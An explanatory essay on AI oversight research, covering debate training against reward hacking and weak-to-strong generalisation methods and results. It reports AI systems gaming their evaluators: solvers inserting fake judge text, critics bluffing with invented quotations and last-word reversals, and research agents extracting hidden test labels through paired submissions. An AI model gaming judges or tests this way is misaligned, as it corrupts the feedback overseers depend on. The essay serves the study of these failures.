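These experiments measured the judge's verdicts, but the original proposal was to train debaters on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One version rewarded solutions that the judge accepted. In the other, the same model also wrote a critique of each solution before the judge voted. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

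| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate raised the best result by about 2 points, closing 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues call this share the "performance gap recovered", though researchers usually measure the gap from the weak supervisor's own score. The team also reports a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's best result was higher, but acknowledges that this figure is overstated because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

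A bigger difference appeared later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This helps when no correct answers are available, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

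### The critic also learns to exploit the judge

In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. But the limits can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

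They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Allowing the solver to respond made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached by training with the normal judge. In preliminary tests, the normal judge had gained nothing from the solver's response, so such responses may be most useful for judges that struggle to check claims themselves.

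In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using correct answers. A critic rewarded for identifying correct solutions learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict learned only slowly. Since critics could learn to recognise correct solutions, the judge was probably limiting progress, either because its verdicts were noisy or because they rarely changed.

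Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment and saw more exploitation. Their debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of their two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. As in Kenton and colleagues' study, the solver became more accurate with debate than with the judge alone. But in the longer debates, the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often, because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

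A solver can keep improving under such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. But the judge's verdicts would be a poor guide to which individual answers to trust.

The difference between the studies has several possible explanations. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and used harder problems and more capable models. They suggest that the Qwen model had little left to learn on the easier problems, which led Wells and colleagues to artificially restrict its reasoning. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to admit that a solution was correct. They used a single random seed and spent more effort improving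 the prompts for debate than for the comparison, so they caution against reading much into the accuracy gain.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic was no better than having none, while Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may do better than a trained one. A smaller test, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by selecting the best of up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming problems. Selecting the attempts that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but further optimisation brought no statistically significant gains.

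### Choosing judges for debates

Debate can make an accurate judge less accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate led mainstream judges to correct about 43 per cent of their initial mistakes but also to abandon about 13 per cent of their correct answers. If both rates held for other judges, debate would help only those who were initially right less than about 76 per cent of the time. A developer should therefore record each judge's answers before and after trial debates, and count corrections and new mistakes separately.

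Candidates' prior beliefs matter most when the whole panel leans the same way. In Rahman and colleagues' study, sceptics ended up almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so an unpopular view isn't a good reason to reject someone. But if everyone starts with the same mistaken belief, their votes will tend to repeat it. Recruiting people who start on different sides and collecting their votes before any discussion should make shared errors less likely.

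Trial debates should also include cases where the critic is wrong. A judge who always follows a critic that is right 85 per cent of the time will score 85 per cent overall and look competent, but will score zero when the critic is wrong. Some of these cases should use the tactics that trained critics have learned, such as invented quotations and last-minute reversals. As with hidden test questions, the developer should keep adding examples from the current model.

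Stated confidence can help decide how much each vote should count, but only if it tracks accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who reported at least 75 per cent confidence after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, and those who reported at least 85 per cent were right 75 per cent of the time. Past results on similar questions may provide better weights. If judges' errors are independent, a judge with accuracy $a$ should have a weight of

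$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A judge who is right 75 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge should outvote two weaker judges but not three. If the weaker judges tend to make the same mistakes, their combined vote should count for less.

People can't judge every debate in training. Wells and colleagues generated 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 in 100 steps. Rahman and colleagues' participants averaged 11 minutes per task, and at that rate judging all these debates would take roughly 9,400 hours. An AI judge therefore has to judge most of them, and Wells and colleagues suggest training it to match people's verdicts on a small sample. The developer should choose the people who judge that sample especially carefully, because the AI judge will learn their mistakes too.

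## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

An AI judge trained on people's verdicts doesn't necessarily learn every mistake in them. Critics and debate are meant to give a model better labels, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on flawed labels and relies on it to generalise correctly despite their errors.

Suppose raters label programs as correct or faulty, and get a fifth of them wrong. If the model learned to write good programs in pretraining, it probably already represents the difference between good and faulty ones in some form. The labels only have to show which distinction it should report, and imperfect labels may be enough for that.

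### Performance gap recovered

Testing this idea requires correct answers to score the result, so researchers can't test it on work that nobody can judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead replaced the human supervisor with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
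2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning the best they would expect from the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

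Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unstable when the gap between the weak supervisors and the ceiling is small. In one sentiment test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the weak supervisors scored 67.7 per cent and the ceiling was 69.4 per cent. A student that scored 63.2 per cent had a PGR of about −2.6, although it was only 4.5 points behind its supervisors.

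### Random mistakes and learnable mistakes

Suppose a weak supervisor is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the ceiling is 100 per cent. If its mistakes are random, four out of five labels are right for every kind of question. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so unless it memorises individual examples, it fits the labels best by always giving the correct answer.

Suppose the supervisor always misreads double negatives, which appear in 20 per cent of the questions, and gets everything else right. Its labels follow a rule the student can learn exactly.

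| The supervisor's mistakes | Student's accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 100 | 1 |
| Half random, half on double negatives | 90 | 0.5 |
| All on double negatives | 80 | 0 |

Real weak supervisors are closer to the last row of the table. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a fixed model that mislabels an example gives it the same wrong label every time, so standard theories of random label noise don't apply. A student can still avoid these mistakes if their pattern is harder to learn than the correct answers. The table assumes the student learns the double-negative rule perfectly, which a real student might not do in brief training.

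### OpenAI's experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The team tested the models on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
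| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Several small steps between models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply a rater preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies |

Students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every case, but some also copied their supervisors' mistakes. These students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

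The confidence loss discourages copying by training the student partly on its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let $w$ be the probability the weak supervisor gives to "yes", and let $s$ be 1 if the student currently favours "yes" and 0 otherwise. The student's training target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes", the target at the final weight is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or 0.825. The student therefore learns to answer "yes" with some confidence, even though the supervisor's label favours "no".

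With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students, perhaps because their own answers were less reliable. The method sets the student's cutoff so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but not open-ended writing.

In chess, students did better when the weak supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without further training, so a positive PGR doesn't show that training on weak labels was worthwhile.

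Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to ordinary training on human feedback, and it had the worst results. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 80, a PGR of 0.1 would put the student at 62. Extra training on the replies, without showing the student which ones raters preferred, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues list the poor result on this task as an open question. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They didn't train another model to maximise the reward models' scores, so judge hacking could have undone the gains.

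A developer might avoid weak labels by collecting correct labels for easy questions and hoping the student generalises to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, students trained on easy puzzles did well overall but were no better on the hardest puzzles than models without this training. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties, though adding harder questions to the training set generally improved accuracy.

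### Why a student can do better than its supervisor

Hunter Lang and colleagues explain the effect by looking at the examples close to each mistake. Suppose a simple program labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. It mislabels "an incredible waste of money", but correctly labels "a horrible waste of money" and many similar complaints.

A student that only counts words can match every label by learning those two words, so it doesn't improve on the labels. A student that represents whole sentences by their meaning places the two complaints close together. To copy the wrong label on one, it would have to separate them or get the other wrong too. If most mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours like this, the mistakes are hard to fit and the student tends to correct them. For the same reason, the student can classify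 reviews that contain neither word and so have no label.

The proof requires that fewer than half of the labels for each true answer are wrong, and that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. Neighbours don't help when the supervisor is wrong about a whole topic, because the neighbours' labels are wrong too. Hunter Lang and colleagues show that researchers can check the condition on neighbours from a finite sample, and their limited experiments gave some evidence that it holds on real data.

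This theory doesn't prove that ordinary training will find the better solution. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that it can for two small image-recognition networks. In the paper's simplified images, some clues are easy to learn and others are hard, as a dog's face might be easier to recognise than its tail. The weak network can't use the hard clues, so it guesses when an image contains only those. If a fifth of the images are like this, it gets about a tenth of all images wrong.

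The strong network can learn the hard clues from images that contain both easy and hard clues, since the weak network labels most of those images correctly. It can then recognise images with only a hard clue, such as a tail. This works only if images with both kinds of clue are common enough, and more common than images with only hard clues.

With plenty of data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the weak labels. In experiments, training it further until it matched all of them lowered its accuracy to roughly the supervisor's level. Burns and colleagues saw a similar fall in language models. With less data, the student fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, and whether it still did well on new images depended on how much data it had.

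Oh and colleagues also describe a result by Charikar and others that, for models that predict numbers, relates the student's gain over its supervisor to the student's misfit. Misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels, so a developer can measure it without knowing the right answers. But a badly trained student will also disagree with its supervisor, so misfit is a good sign only when there is some other reason to trust the student.

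### When the student uses its own answers

If the student already knows the answer to a question, a weak label can only make its answer worse. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore train a predictor of whether the student knows the answer. To build it, they have the student answer science questions from the ARC dataset and check its answers against the correct ones.

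On new questions, the student trains on its own answer if the predictor estimates at least an 80 per cent chance that the answer is right. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR) when a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one.

| Questions | Weak labels only | Confidence loss | Predictor trained but not used | Selective method |
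|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Reading, yes or no | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Reading and common sense | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the control shown in the fourth column, the student trained on the weak labels and learned to make the ARC predictions, but never used those predictions to choose labels. The control produced about a third to three-quarters of the method's improvement over weak labels alone, so some of the method's success seems to come from the extra training on true labels.

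The predictor also has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. When given one science question the student could answer and one it couldn't, the predictor ranked the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. On school mathematics problems the figure was 48 per cent, slightly worse than chance. A developer who used the predictor on those problems would replace weak labels almost at random, and the student would train on its own mistakes.

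### Combining several weak supervisors

Human raters sometimes have to judge unfamiliar material, such as scans from a new type of machine. Jeon and colleagues imitated this by training weak supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another. When they distorted images in 19 ways, strong models trained on these labels did worse than their supervisors for 11 of the distortions.

The RAVEN method uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. RAVEN then alternates between updating the student to fit the supervisors' weighted labels and updating the weights so that the weighted labels fit the student's predictions. It resembles the Dawid-Skene model, except that RAVEN uses the student's predictions to help decide which supervisors to trust.

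With three supervisors, RAVEN's average PGR on unfamiliar images was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for equal weights and 0.02 for a single supervisor. A large gap remained. On photographs from wildlife cameras, RAVEN raised accuracy from 44 to 53 per cent, against a ceiling of 95. It did better at aligning a language model, where supervisors trained on judgments of helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. Its PGR on that task was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for equal weights.

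RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without using true labels for the new data, an ability that would be very useful for choosing among raters. But the supervisors had learned from true labels on the original data, and in most tests they differed only in their random starting values. If most of them make the same mistake on unfamiliar data, the student can learn that mistake during the first stage and then give more weight to the supervisors that make it.

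### Learning when to trust a weak supervisor

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, examine the weak supervisor's internal state for signs that an answer is wrong. When a language model answers, its last layer produces a long list of numbers that summarises the question and the answer so far. A trust function is a small network that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The developer trains the student only on the most trusted labels.

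To train the trust function, the team needed questions with known answers. For general knowledge, they used one exam benchmark and then applied the function to five others. For competition mathematics, they used easier problems, and for chess, labelled puzzles from the same collection. The results below are the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model sizes | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
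|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the larger Qwen3 chess experiment, the weak supervisor solved only 6.9 per cent of puzzles, yet about 95 per cent of the labels the trust function kept were right. The student beat one trained on the same number of true labels, mainly because the trust function had selected more useful puzzles. When the team replaced the trusted labels with true ones for the same puzzles, accuracy was almost unchanged at 43.6 per cent. Using each student as the next supervisor, from the smallest model up to the largest, raised final accuracy to 48.2 per cent. With the OLMo2 models, students trained on trusted labels still did much worse than those trained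 on true labels.

With filtering, the knowledge and mathematics students in the table scored only about one point or less higher than with random weak labels, but some other students gained more. In knowledge, filtering raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model from 74.7 to 80.9 per cent, close to the 81.2 it reached with true labels. In mathematics, filtering raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 19.6 to 22.0 per cent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their results "near-lossless" using a measure called recovery, which starts from the untrained student's score instead of the weak supervisor's. Recovery is therefore a stricter test than PGR for a student that is already good. In the table's knowledge example, the supervisor scored 52.6 per cent, so the 14-billion-parameter student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any training.

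The trust function worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs an area where correct labels are available, and there is no proof that its estimates will still be good where nobody can check them.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) sorts labels without a trained trust function. Several automatic raters check each step in a model's reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. The method groups steps by whether the raters agree about them and whether they tend to agree about similar steps, then uses these groups to choose training data. Its developers report competitive results with fewer labels, but the raters are given the correct final answer to each question, so the method still depends on true labels.

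### Claude agents as researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. The researchers used a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a pretrained model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a separate workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments, share findings on a forum and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

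Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work. The project cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

Most of the agents' ideas combined familiar ones. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a pattern inside the strong model that behaved like a judgment of which reply was better. It then favoured students whose answers were confident and did not change when the order of the replies was reversed. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept examples whose weak labels matched those of their neighbours in the strong model's representation, much as Hunter Lang and colleagues' theory would suggest.

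### The noise-model method

One of the leading methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It works as follows.

1. Ask the strong model which reply is better before any training. Use several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one reply each time.
2. For each comparison, note the weak supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
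3. Fit a noise model that uses these four facts to estimate the weak supervisor's chance of error. The method chooses the version that makes the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the strong model's preference, giving a probability that each reply is better. Adjust how decisive these probabilities are.
5. Train the student on these probabilities.
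6. Use the student's improved predictions to fit the noise model again and recalculate the probabilities. Carry out this cycle of training and re-estimation twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better, but the weak supervisor chooses B. If the noise model estimates that the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on comparisons like this, the odds in favour of A are

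$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.56,$$

so A still has a 61 per cent chance of being better. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 21 per cent.

This is close to Dawid-Skene with two raters, one of them the student, and error rates that vary between items. It uses no true labels, but like Dawid-Skene, it can treat a bias that both models share as evidence.

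### Results on other tasks and a larger model

The team tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, adjusting their settings but not the methods. The more effective one had a PGR of 0.94 in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, and the code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial judgments, which were poor for code.

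The researchers also tried the noise-model method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They think the method failed because the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had only asked it to pick A or B immediately, so letting it reason first might work better.

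Anthropic's shorter account says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it used the noise-model method, which scored 0.78. The trial therefore leaves open whether the best method would fail on a larger model. Still, the failure shows that a large gain on two small models may not carry over to the systems a developer wants to train.

### How the agents gamed the score

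The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer, ignoring the weak supervisor. In coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Some wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.

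Some agents also extracted the hidden test labels by submitting two sets of predictions that differed on only one question. The set that scored higher had the correct label for that question. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. One agent tried many random starting values, kept the model that scored best on the test and used it to train the next one.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. The team also chose the chat task for the main competition because it was harder to exploit.

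Even honest agents could choose their methods by repeatedly checking the test score, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. The tests on other tasks are better evidence that the agents found something useful, because the researchers chose the methods before running those tests.

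### Replacing the weak model with people

The weak supervisor in all these experiments is a model, and a student may copy people's mistakes more easily than a model's. Language models are trained on human writing, which repeats popular misconceptions many times but gives them much less reason to learn the particular confusions of a small model. If raters mark a misconception as true, a student could learn either to give the true answer or to predict what raters believe. Both fit the labels where raters are right, but only predicting raters' beliefs also fits the labels where they are wrong.

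Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their results look too good. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, which offers some reassurance, but those mistakes came from small models and may be hard for larger ones to imitate. Early experiments in which the team varied the kind of mistake address the concern better. Students did better when the mistakes were hard to imitate, but the confidence loss could help even when they were easy. The team also suggests having young schoolchildren supervise a current model, which would test the comparison with people more directly.

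Another objection is that the strong model may have learned the answers from human-written text during pretraining. A benchmark's science questions, or close variants, probably appear online. The weak labels might then only prompt the model to repeat what it has read. That would be harder with knowledge that no one has written down.

Burns and colleagues tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. They trained one of these models on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. The student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore draw out abilities that a model didn't learn from labelled examples. But the test used everyday categories that are visible in the pictures, so it is only modest evidence that the same holds for knowledge no human expert has.

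The ceiling is also a problem when the task is to predict preferences. In the ChatGPT experiment, the "correct" labels were human raters' choices, so a student with a PGR of 1 would predict those choices as well as the ceiling model, which was trained on them directly. If the raters preferred flattering replies, the ceiling model would rate those replies higher too, and a student that learned not to could have a lower PGR.

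When nobody has correct labels, a developer can't calculate PGR. The usual reply is that researchers can develop a method on tasks with known answers and then use it elsewhere, as with sandwiching. The confidence loss and the noise-model method make this possible in principle because neither needs true labels for training. A developer could also improve the weak labels before training on them, for example by letting raters read a debate.

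But someone still has to choose the method, its settings and when to stop, and the best choices vary between tasks. Anthropic could tell from a held-out evaluation that its method had barely helped Sonnet 4. On work that nobody can judge, the developer could see that the student disagreed with its raters, but not which disagreements were corrections and which were new mistakes.
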